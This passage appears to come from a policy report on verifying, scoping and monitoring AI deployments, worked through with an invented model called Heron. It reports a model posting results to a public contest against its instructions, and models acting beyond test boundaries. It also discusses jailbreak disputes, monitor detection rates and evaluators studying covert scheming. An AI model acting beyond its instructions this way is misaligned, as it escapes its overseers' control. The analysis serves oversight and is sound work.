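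Cai and colleagues examined how well such methods work against a provider that wants to save money without getting caught. One method is to train a classifier to recognise a model by its style. Earlier work had reported about 98% accuracy in telling different models apart this way, but when Cai and colleagues tried to distinguish a model from a compressed copy of itself, accuracy was around 50%, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name is easy to defeat, because a system prompt can instruct it to claim to be another model. The two-sample test worked poorly on smaller models, and on larger ones it lost almost all its power when the provider swapped the model for only one request in five.

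A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Comparing the probabilities that models assign to each word gives stronger evidence, but the probabilities vary with hardware and software, and many providers withhold them. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software-only method works reliably against a determined provider.

Some of the hardest substitutions to detect may also matter least. A compressed copy scored almost the same as the original on most benchmarks, so a finding about the original's abilities would probably apply to the copy. Those benchmarks did not measure refusals, however, and the two systems' wording could differ little on average but greatly on a few dangerous requests.

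Text-based tests have little to examine when a model acts as an agent, because many services discard the text accompanying a tool call and return only the action. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, instead give a model choices between tools and record how often it picks each one. They argue that recent training builds these preferences into the weights, so the preferences mostly persist when the prompt changes.

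*AgentProv* reports that the method detected every substitution across 630 pairs of checkpoints. It wrongly reported a substitution 7% of the time when the researchers added system prompts to otherwise genuine models, compared with 67% for the test by Gao and colleagues and 53% for the rank-based test. A 7% false-alarm rate is still high when substitution is rare. If one host in a hundred were serving the wrong model and the others had all added prompts, we would expect about seven false alarms for each correct detection.

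Whether those are false alarms depends on the claim being tested. Wang and colleagues want to know whether a host is running the advertised weights, and a host can add a prompt and still be doing so. Someone relying on a safety evaluation wants to know whether the served system is the one tested, and to them an added prompt may be the change that matters most. A method designed to ignore the prompt would miss that change, as would a hash of the weights.

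### How many requests a comparison takes

An outsider can also measure the failure rate that the safety claim is about and see whether it has changed. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the failure rates of the two systems. The number of requests to send to each is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when the systems are the same (5% significance). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a difference of the stated size (80% power). For rates of 5% and 10%:

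n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0900) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

| Failure rates to tell apart | Requests to each system |
|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

In each row the second system fails twice as often as the first, but the comparison takes about ten times as many requests when failures are ten times rarer. Heron refused 990 of 1,000 harmful requests in May. If its failure rate doubled to 2% in June, sending a fresh set of 1,000 requests to each version would reveal the change less than half the time. Sending both versions the same requests and comparing the results request by request can help if the two versions tend to fail on the same requests.

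A company would close most outsiders' accounts before they could send 23,500 requests for help with weapons. Repeated testing also raises the risk of false alarms. At a 5% significance level, someone who made a fresh comparison every week for a year would have about a 93% chance of wrongly concluding at least once that an unchanged system had changed (1 − 0.95^52). A stricter significance level would reduce false alarms but require even more requests.

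### Inspectors on the casino floor

Gambling regulators faced a similar problem with slot machines. Playing a machine thousands of times is a slow way to find out whether it pays what it should, so they check its software directly. In Nevada, manufacturers need the state's approval for new gaming devices and for modifications to approved ones. Testers examine the program and record its digital signature, a hash-like code calculated from the software. An inspector can later read the signature from the machine in the casino and compare it with the approved one. GLI-11, a technical standard that many gambling regulators use, requires machines to let an outside device perform this kind of check.

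Such spot checks can be efficient. If 5% of a large operator's machines ran unapproved software, an inspector who checked 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that the operator cannot predict which machines the inspector will choose and cannot change them during the visit. Regulators must also be able to trust their own staff. In the 1990s, a programmer at Nevada's gambling regulator used his position to rig slot machines.

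A slot machine is easier to check than Heron because it is a box in a known place, and the software inside it controls the game. Heron runs on many servers, its parts may be in different buildings, and its operator could redirect users to other machines as soon as the inspector left. Remote attestation would, in effect, check the machine each time someone used it.

Until that is widely available, site visits could provide some of the verification. In a hardware taxonomy, Ansari rates physical inspection as possible today, and Scher and Thiergart argue that access to data centres can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Inspectors could hash the weights, prompts and filters on randomly chosen servers and compare the hashes with a register. They would need a legal right of entry, and the register would have to contain hashes recorded at the time of the evaluation.

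### What a verified match leaves open

Attestation can confirm that the system in use is the one tested even if the test was worthless. In Attestable Audits, the hash of the questions proves that nobody altered them after the auditor and regulator agreed on them, but the signatures will be just as valid if the questions miss the model's most dangerous ability. Scher and Thiergart expected that many important properties of AI systems might remain impossible to verify even with secure chips and authentic models, because the science of evaluation was still young.

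A match also cannot show that a system behaves in use as it did in the test, as the Volkswagen case made clear.

In the earlier worked example, reliable attestation would rule out a replacement and so lower the risk after a pass from 10.6% to 2.3%, but lowering it further would require a better test.

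## What does limiting an approval to certain users, uses or periods achieve?

A developer that cannot improve its test can ask for a *scoped approval*, which is a permission limited to a stated configuration, group of users, purpose or period. A scoped approval needs less evidence than a general release because it rests on a narrower claim.

The same test result might justify a small release but not a large one. Suppose testing has shown, with 95% confidence, that Heron's failure rate is below 0.1%. If a few researchers send it 500 similar requests, the expected number of failures is at most 0.5. If the public sends it five million, the expected number could be as high as 5,000.

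### Six kinds of limit

| Limit | Example for Heron | Mismatch it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Only the weights, prompt and filters in a named manifest | The laboratory serves a different system from the one it tested |
| User | Staff of named vaccine laboratories | The users are more hostile or less careful than the testers assumed |
| Purpose | Analysing vaccine experiments | Requests differ from those in the test |
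| Tool access | Literature search, but no laboratory robots | Heron gains abilities from tools the test left out |
| Number of users | At most 200 people | Heavy use brings out failures too rare for the test to find |
| Expiry date | Three months | The system, its users or methods of attack change gradually |

The limit on configuration protects the identity claim. The others mostly protect the premise that people use the system under conditions the test covered.

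Some limits are much easier to enforce than others. The laboratory can leave a tool disconnected, but it cannot read a user's intentions, and a vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker may ask the same question about how a virus enters a cell. A cap on the number of users works well against failures that each do moderate harm, but less well if a single misuse could be catastrophic, because the one dangerous person may be among the 200.

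A permission with an expiry date lapses unless the developer produces current evidence, whereas one without an expiry date continues until someone shows a problem. Even a trigger rule therefore works like a clearance rule at each renewal.

### An approval for Heron

Suppose eight public laboratories want Heron's help with vaccine research, but its pathogen filter blocks most of their questions. The invented approval below takes several of its headings from *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which lists what an independent verifier's record should include.

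| Term | Content |
|---|---|
| System | Heron, manifest 5e19, with the pathogen filter off and the cyberattack filter on |
| Users | Up to 200 named staff of the eight laboratories, who sign in with a physical security key |
| Purpose | Planning and analysing vaccine experiments |
| Excluded uses | Making any pathogen more harmful or easier to spread; sharing access with outsiders |
| Tools | Search of published papers and statistics software; no control of equipment and no ordering of materials |
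| Human decisions | A biosafety officer approves each experiment before anyone carries it out |
| Evidence | Ability tests and attack tests of this manifest in August, with both tools connected |
| Not reviewed | Photographs, so image input stays off |
| Period | 1 September to 30 November |

The approval ends on 30 November unless the approving body renews it on new evidence. It ends earlier if:

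- the manifest changes, except for a filter update that passes tests agreed in advance;
- someone outside the list gains access and the laboratory cannot close the route within a day;
- someone finds a repeatable way past the cyberattack filter that gives more help than public tools do;
- anyone uses Heron for an excluded purpose;
- the laboratory fails to report one of these events within two days.

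If the approval ends, the researchers go back to the ordinary filtered version of Heron. This fallback makes the conditions more credible, because an approving body will hesitate to end an approval if that would leave hospitals or laboratories with no system to use.

The condition about getting past the filter is the hardest to apply because people can disagree about whether a flaw gives an attacker anything new, as Anthropic and the US government did in June 2026.

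### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. About 200 firms had access by early June, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a successor, which "share the same underlying model" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, but its filters passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5 and released it only to Glasswing partners. Its launch announcement also described a planned version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards kept.

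Three days later, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. Executive Order 14409, issued ten days earlier, did not let the government block a release, but export law let it bar foreign nationals from using the models, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Willison's script, which was testing the service every minute, lost access at 9:59 pm.

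The government said a trusted partner had found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon.

Anthropic and the government dispute how serious the flaw was. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos and that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious result. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the government's account that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the restricted model's full cyber abilities. An unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything.

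CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of outside specialists sided with Anthropic and signed an open letter against the controls. One signatory, Katie Moussouris, had read the research and thought it showed no real bypass, though Anthropic had given her the copy.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day with an additional filter.

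| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Everyone, with strong safeguards | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers |
| 1 July | Everyone, with an additional filter | A set of US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

Anthropic's account mentions no change to the underlying model during these weeks. The order of 12 June treated its two versions alike, although the reported bypass concerned only Fable's safeguards. After that, permission depended on the safeguards and the users. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, but kept the more heavily protected Fable off the market, presumably because it trusted the small group that would use Mythos. A rule that applied to the weights would have had to allow both versions or neither.

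This kind of split works only as long as the safeguards do. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic had considered the version without safeguards too risky for the public, so if people could easily get around Fable's filters, its general release would carry similar risks. Before the launch, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But Anthropic disclosed that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

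### What the government has confirmed

Anthropic says the additional filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. It also says researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also cites Anthropic, not CAISI, for that verdict. Outsiders may struggle to verify it because officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

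Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that his department had withdrawn the export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after evaluating the "diversion risks now presented" by the models and working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that a letter from Lutnick, seen by Reuters, recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

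The government has confirmed a review and a set of conditions, but not the 99% figure or CAISI's verdict. "If circumstances change" is a poor condition for ending a permission, because neither side can tell in advance what would meet it.

Anthropic has begun drafting a more precise scale for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. An approval could then specify the score at which it would be suspended. But a high score would suspend products made by some of the companies drafting the scale, so someone else should set the threshold.

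### The limits on Astra

OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way in September 2026. It kept the model's most advanced cyber functions for a small group of "alpha testers". Fortune (2026) reported that these included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Approved customers of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders, got a version that permits common defensive tasks. The general public got a more restricted version. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse.

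Anthropic gave its two versions different names, but reports use the name Astra for all of OpenAI's versions. Readers of an Astra evaluation therefore have to find out which level of access it covered. For example, the AI Security Institute tested Astra with its cyber filters off, so those results are probably a better guide to the testers' version than to the public version.

### Certifying a service

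Kalkar and colleagues would extend this approach to outside certification. They propose that an independent verifier's finding should apply to "a defined AI-enabled service or decision process" rather than to a developer, a model family or a brand. A new version of the model, or a transformative change to the technology around it, would require a review and reassessment. A finding about one user group, workflow or jurisdiction would not automatically apply to another. In their example, one company uses a model to draft emails and another uses it to screen job applicants, and only the screening may need an independent evaluation.

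This proposal would let a verifier certify Fable without implying anything about Mythos. It would also prevent a developer from using one good result to advertise its whole range.

The cost would be considerable, since one model can support thousands of services. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to reserve independent verification for services that pose serious risks. They also acknowledge that companies building on someone else's model rarely have the information they need from its developer for a proper evaluation. Their organisations promote independent evaluation, so they have some interest in giving it a broad role.

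American law has so far taken a different approach. In September 2026 California passed a law that lets the state recognise qualified verifiers but does not require anyone to use them. From 2028 Illinois will require annual audits of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk, but not of each service built on their models.

### Users who should not have access

People can lie to get into a restricted programme or borrow the access of someone who qualifies. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a personal blog post, states that outsiders reached the restricted preview of Mythos partly through a contractor's access. People may also use a restricted model without knowing it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that a company's internal tools may automatically send employees'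 requests to a controlled model.

Some leakage is likely even if every organisation is careful. If each of 200 approved organisations independently had a 1% chance of giving an outsider access in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 87% (1 − 0.99^200).

Developers can make leaks rarer and easier to trace. OpenAI vets and authenticates members of its cyber programme, and Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks. Combining limits also reduces what an impostor can do, since someone who lied their way into Anthropic's planned biology programme would still face the cyber safeguards. But a limit on users can't make a leak impossible, so the approving body should refuse approval if a single dishonest user could cause a catastrophe.

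### Pressure to widen the limits

Limiting access also limits sales. Anthropic at first let only a handful of organisations use a Mythos-level model, but released a public version less than three months later (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The release came just over a week after the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). When OpenAI released Astra in stages, users were frustrated, and chief executive Sam Altman apologised and promised broader access soon (TechRadar, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*).

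None of this proves that either company lowered its standards. An Anthropic executive told Nolan that the company released Fable because it had become more confident in its safeguards. Anthropic had also said in April that it hoped to release Mythos-level abilities widely once it had strong enough protections. The timing is consistent with both lower standards and greater confidence in safeguards.

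It is better to judge each expansion by the new evidence that accompanied it. If Heron's approval grew from 200 users to 2,000, with each sending as many requests as before, the laboratory would need about ten times as many clean trials to keep the same limit on expected failures. Treating every expansion as a new approval would make this requirement explicit. A developer that sets its own limits can still waive the requirement, so the protection is stronger if an outside body controls renewal.

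### Who gets access first

Early access to a model that finds security flaws is valuable, because its users can repair their software before others can. The Glasswing partners include Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, while a small hospital with old computers may need the help more. Limits by nationality can exclude whole countries, and Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch". *Fable's Return and Fallout* raises a related concern about developers, that established companies might capture the approval process and leave only a small number of models able to pass. (The article discloses that its publisher's founder sits on Amazon's board.)

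A good argument for starting with some large companies is that a repair to software used by a billion people protects all of them. Small organisations can also benefit from repairs they did not make. But this does not justify choosing partners privately. Anthropic planned a programme that cybersecurity organisations could apply to. An approving body could require published criteria and reasons for each refusal, and could reserve places for small organisations. The companies given access first would still have some head start, but an expiry date would at least force the approving body to reconsider who has access.

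### Weights that anyone can copy

Anthropic could withdraw Fable worldwide in under five hours because it controlled access to the model. A developer cannot recall published weights, so an expiry date on the approval cannot end their use. A licence can forbid dangerous uses, but someone planning an attack will ignore it.

A developer can still limit access before publishing a model's weights. It could offer a hosted version to a small group, expand access as evidence accumulates, and publish the weights only if the evidence shows that the model is safe for any user, with any tools, for as long as copies exist. A weak model may meet that standard easily. If a model's safety depends on its filters or on who uses it, the developer should keep the weights private, because it cannot control either after publishing them.

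Limits on hosted models also achieve less when attackers can use models with published weights. Anthropic says that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open model, was among the models that could reproduce the most serious result in the Amazon report. If Anthropic is right, attackers could already have got that ability elsewhere, so restricting Fable could not have kept it from them.

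## How far can monitoring after release replace testing before it?

A cap on users or an expiry date limits the harm that an unnoticed change to Heron can do, but neither reveals the change. *Monitoring*, in which software or people review what a system does in use, makes knowing about the change less important. If a monitor detects the June system helping someone grow a pathogen, the laboratory has a reason to act, whether or not the May system would have given the same help. Monitoring does not rely on the identity claim because it observes the system people are using, with their own requests and tools.

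NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six leading AI companies pledged, in a voluntary White House accord in September 2026, to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions. But monitoring after release often finds a harmful event only after it has happened, while testing before release can prevent the first one.

### Records, definitions and authority

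Srivastava's framework sets a demanding standard for detection, which must cover harmful effects as well as technical errors and be quick enough for a named person to act before the harm exceeds what the organisation can tolerate.

To begin with, somebody needs access to the records. Heron's laboratory has the conversations, while a regulator has only what the laboratory passes on.

The reviewers also need to define what they are looking for. Srivastava separates failures from harms, because a safeguard may contain a failure before it reaches anyone, and a system can do harm while working as intended. For example, Heron might correctly answer an innocent-looking question from someone planning an attack. A definition limited to errors would miss this, but one that covered every odd answer would give the reviewers more cases than they could check.

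Someone must then have the authority to act on a finding, ideally without first having to persuade the people whose product it is. The laboratory must also be able to withdraw the system, which it cannot do once the weights are published.

### How many events happen before anyone acts

The following numbers are invented. Suppose Heron causes a harmful event once in 100,000 uses, and people use it a million times a day, so there are ten events a day. The monitors detect each event with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. On average, the first detection comes with the fifth event (1/0.2), after half a day. The laboratory then needs two days to confirm the problem and withdraw Heron, during which about 20 further events follow. If *d* is the probability of detection, *r* the number of events a day and *T* the response time in days:

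events before withdrawal ≈ 1/*d* + *r* × *T* = 5 + 20 = 25

The laboratory may be unlucky. There is about an 11% chance (0.8^10) that the monitors miss all of the first ten events.

| Chance of detecting each event | Response time | Events up to first detection | Events during response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 days | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 100% | 2 days | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| 20% | 2 hours | 5 | about 1 | about 6 |
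| 2% | 2 days | 50 | 20 | 70 |

In this example, perfect detection would prevent only four events, while responding within two hours would prevent about nineteen. A laboratory in this position should spend its money on keeping someone on call who can switch the system off.

Whether 25 events are tolerable depends on how much harm each one does. If each is a mistaken $40 refund, the total loss is $1,000, and monitoring may be a sensible alternative to months of testing. Monitoring that detects events only after they happen can't replace testing if each event is a successful attack with a pathogen, because even the best row of the table includes at least one.

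Monitoring can still help against a catastrophe that takes time to prepare. Someone building a weapon might ask Heron for help ten times. If monitors had an independent 20% chance of detecting each request, they would have an 89% chance of detecting at least one. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because whatever hides the first request from the monitors will probably hide the next nine.

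The example also shows that a small trial release limits harm but provides only weak evidence that a larger release would be safe. If people use Heron only 1,000 times a day, a harmful event occurs about once in 100 days, and the first detection comes after 500 days on average. A 90-day trial has only about a 16% chance of detecting a harmful event.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an unreleased model that can work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI had allowed limited internal use of the model on the condition that it was monitored. It paused access after the model took unwanted actions that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

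OpenAI then wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, trained the model further, improved the monitoring, and gave users more ability to inspect and interrupt the model's work. When it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access under continued monitoring, and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

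In this case, monitoring caught a problem that a test had missed. OpenAI had the records, and it had the authority and the ability to withdraw the model. It also used what it learned to improve its tests.

The evidence for restoring access is harder to assess. OpenAI did not say how many incidents occurred or what share the new safeguards caught, and it acknowledges that the model may not repeat an action when someone replays the situation. The company also wrote the conditions, judged whether it had met them, and published the account afterwards. When the monitor pauses a session, the employee using the model can resume it if the alarm was false. That saves time, but the employee presumably wants the work finished, so a stricter rule would require a second person to approve resuming after a serious alarm.

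Withdrawing the model could not undo one incident. Although the model had been told to post results only on the company's internal chat service, it also submitted them to a public contest for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Sharing a faster way to train a small model did no obvious damage, but dangerous information could have spread in the same way.

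### Use inside the laboratory

A rule that applies at release would not have covered OpenAI's model, because nobody outside the company was using it. Staff may start working with a model before its pre-release tests, and some models are never released.

Internal use is in some ways the easiest to monitor, because the company knows who the users are, keeps the records and can cut off access in minutes. But a model inside the laboratory may work on the company's own software, and outsiders have little chance of noticing if something goes wrong. METR examined this danger in a report on agents that might deliberately cause harm within an AI company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence. They could decide which of that evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the report.

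According to an analysis Ansari cites, the EU's AI Act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions. However, Ansari adds that nobody has worked out in detail how the Act's duties would apply to a model's day-to-day use.

Testing a model also means using it, which can do harm. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a test. The break-in at Hugging Face in July also began in an evaluation. A clearance rule cannot prevent such incidents, because the developer has to run the model to find out whether it passes. Monitoring therefore has to start before the first evaluation. A developer could also reasonably be expected to run at least a quick set of tests before giving a new model to its staff.

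### What incident reports can show

A duty to report incidents gets information from the company that has the records to an authority that might act on it, but reporting can be slow. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours, and in the example above, 30 more events would occur in that time if the laboratory left Heron running, so a reporting deadline can't replace a duty to stop the harm.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines two American reporting schemes for self-driving cars. California collected reports of *disengagements*, when a test car stopped driving itself, along with the distance each company drove. A federal order requires companies to report certain crashes. Both schemes are useful for noticing problems, but they do not show which company's cars are safest, because companies drive in different places and conditions, several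 reports may describe the same crash, and some companies have better access to crash information than others.

The crash reports also lack a measure of *exposure*, which is the number of opportunities for something to go wrong. If one AI system produces ten incidents in a million uses and another produces a hundred in a hundred million, the second has ten times as many incidents but a tenth of the rate. California alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each may be serious, but calculating how often OpenAI's systems misbehave would also require a count of the tasks they carried out.

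Usually only the operator knows how much a system has been used. Lin and colleagues cite a study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars, which compared their crash rates with those of human drivers. The comparison was possible because the researchers had the mileage. They had it because Waymo was involved, but its involvement also gave outsiders a reason to want an independent check. Even that many miles is too few to show a difference in rare, severe crashes, which takes hundreds of millions of miles.

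Under-reporting is the most obvious objection to relying on incident reports. A company that looks hard for incidents will report more of them than a careless rival, and may look worse as a result. Penalties for concealment help only when someone discovers what a company hid.

A better reply is to measure how much the monitors miss, and Srivastava's framework includes an independent test for this. Suppose an auditor inserts 100 staged incidents into Heron's traffic and the monitors flag 20. If real incidents are about as easy to spot, ten reports in a month suggest about 50 incidents occurred. If nobody has tested the monitors, an absence of reports is weak evidence that no incidents occurred. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that METR recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitors and that the two have preliminarily agreed on a broader exercise.

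### Privacy

Monitoring requires a company to examine what people type, and people confide in chatbots about illness, debt and crime. Ansari notes that checking individual requests raises more serious privacy problems than checking how a company trains its models, and that the law in this area is less developed than the technology.

False alarms make the problem worse when the event is rare. If Heron's monitors wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless uses, they flag about 1,000 harmless uses a day, along with two of the ten harmful ones. Human reviewers would read 500 innocent people's conversations for every real incident they found.

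A company can make monitoring less intrusive by letting software do the first screening, deleting records after a fixed period, and giving regulators totals instead of conversations, but the privacy objection remains. Searching conversations for help with biological weapons is easier to justify than searching them for rudeness, so the list of events that monitors search for should be short and public.

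### Repeated tests of the live system

Outsiders can monitor a live system without reading anyone's conversations by sending it their own requests, either to look for changes in its behaviour or to attack its safeguards. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of a company update, Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, had been attacking the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 every week since May 2025, with access to tools the public does not have.

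A later case shows why it matters to test the final system. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the Institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. But the Institute could not properly test that version. Transformer concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word. This understates the evidence a little, because the outside testers' results are some evidence, even though OpenAI ran the exercise itself. If the Institute had been able to attack the live service the day after launch, it would have tested whatever OpenAI had released.

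Each test still shows only how the system behaves at the time of the test. If Heron's laboratory weakened a filter just after a weekly test, up to 70 harmful events could occur before the next test. The testers also send far fewer requests than the public does, so they are better at finding a weakness by deliberate attack than at noticing a rare accident.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed closer oversight, with independent evaluators working inside AI companies. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies the proposal on the grounds that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but evaluators can see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

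The companies and evaluators soon disagreed about what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should be free to report key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

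Ten days later, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team such access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

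OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations and narrower terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some details.

| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data or model architecture |
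| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of a Risk Report | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; restricted contact with staff |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run |
| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
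| OpenAI: Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

Critics said that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

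Employees may be reluctant to talk in any case, and an evaluator learns less from staff who are afraid to speak. OpenAI dismissed three people that autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

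Embedded evaluators could also settle the identity claim directly, without reading customers' conversations, by comparing the company's records of what it tested with its records of what it is serving. METR's access at Anthropic may be broad enough for this, since it extends to company practices. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

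The broader objection is that this is still self-policing, because the companies choose the evaluators and can decline to renew the arrangement. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, Faculty, belongs to Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter from a group of evaluators who argued that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company they evaluate.

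Even so, invited evaluators sometimes publish unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated AI research and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a staff survey the report relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. This kind of review is better than self-assessment, but METR could only publish its criticism, and Anthropic decided how to respond.

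Amodei himself had proposed a stronger arrangement in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his call for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block or withdraw models, as American regulators can ground aircraft. Such an agency could act on a monitoring report when the company would rather wait. But if a single event would be catastrophic, the agency would have to act before release, so it would still depend on testing.

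## Should obligations fall on the developer rather than on each model?

Many of the rules described so far attach a permission to a system, which is a problem because the system changes. The company behind Heron changes much more slowly. By the time a regulator has examined the May version, the public is using the June one, but the company probably still has the same testing team, security staff and process for approving updates. *Entity-based regulation* puts the legal duties on the company.

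### The case for regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to companies based on their size and activities. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. The company's duties could then extend to all its risky activities, including how it tests, guards and uses its models.

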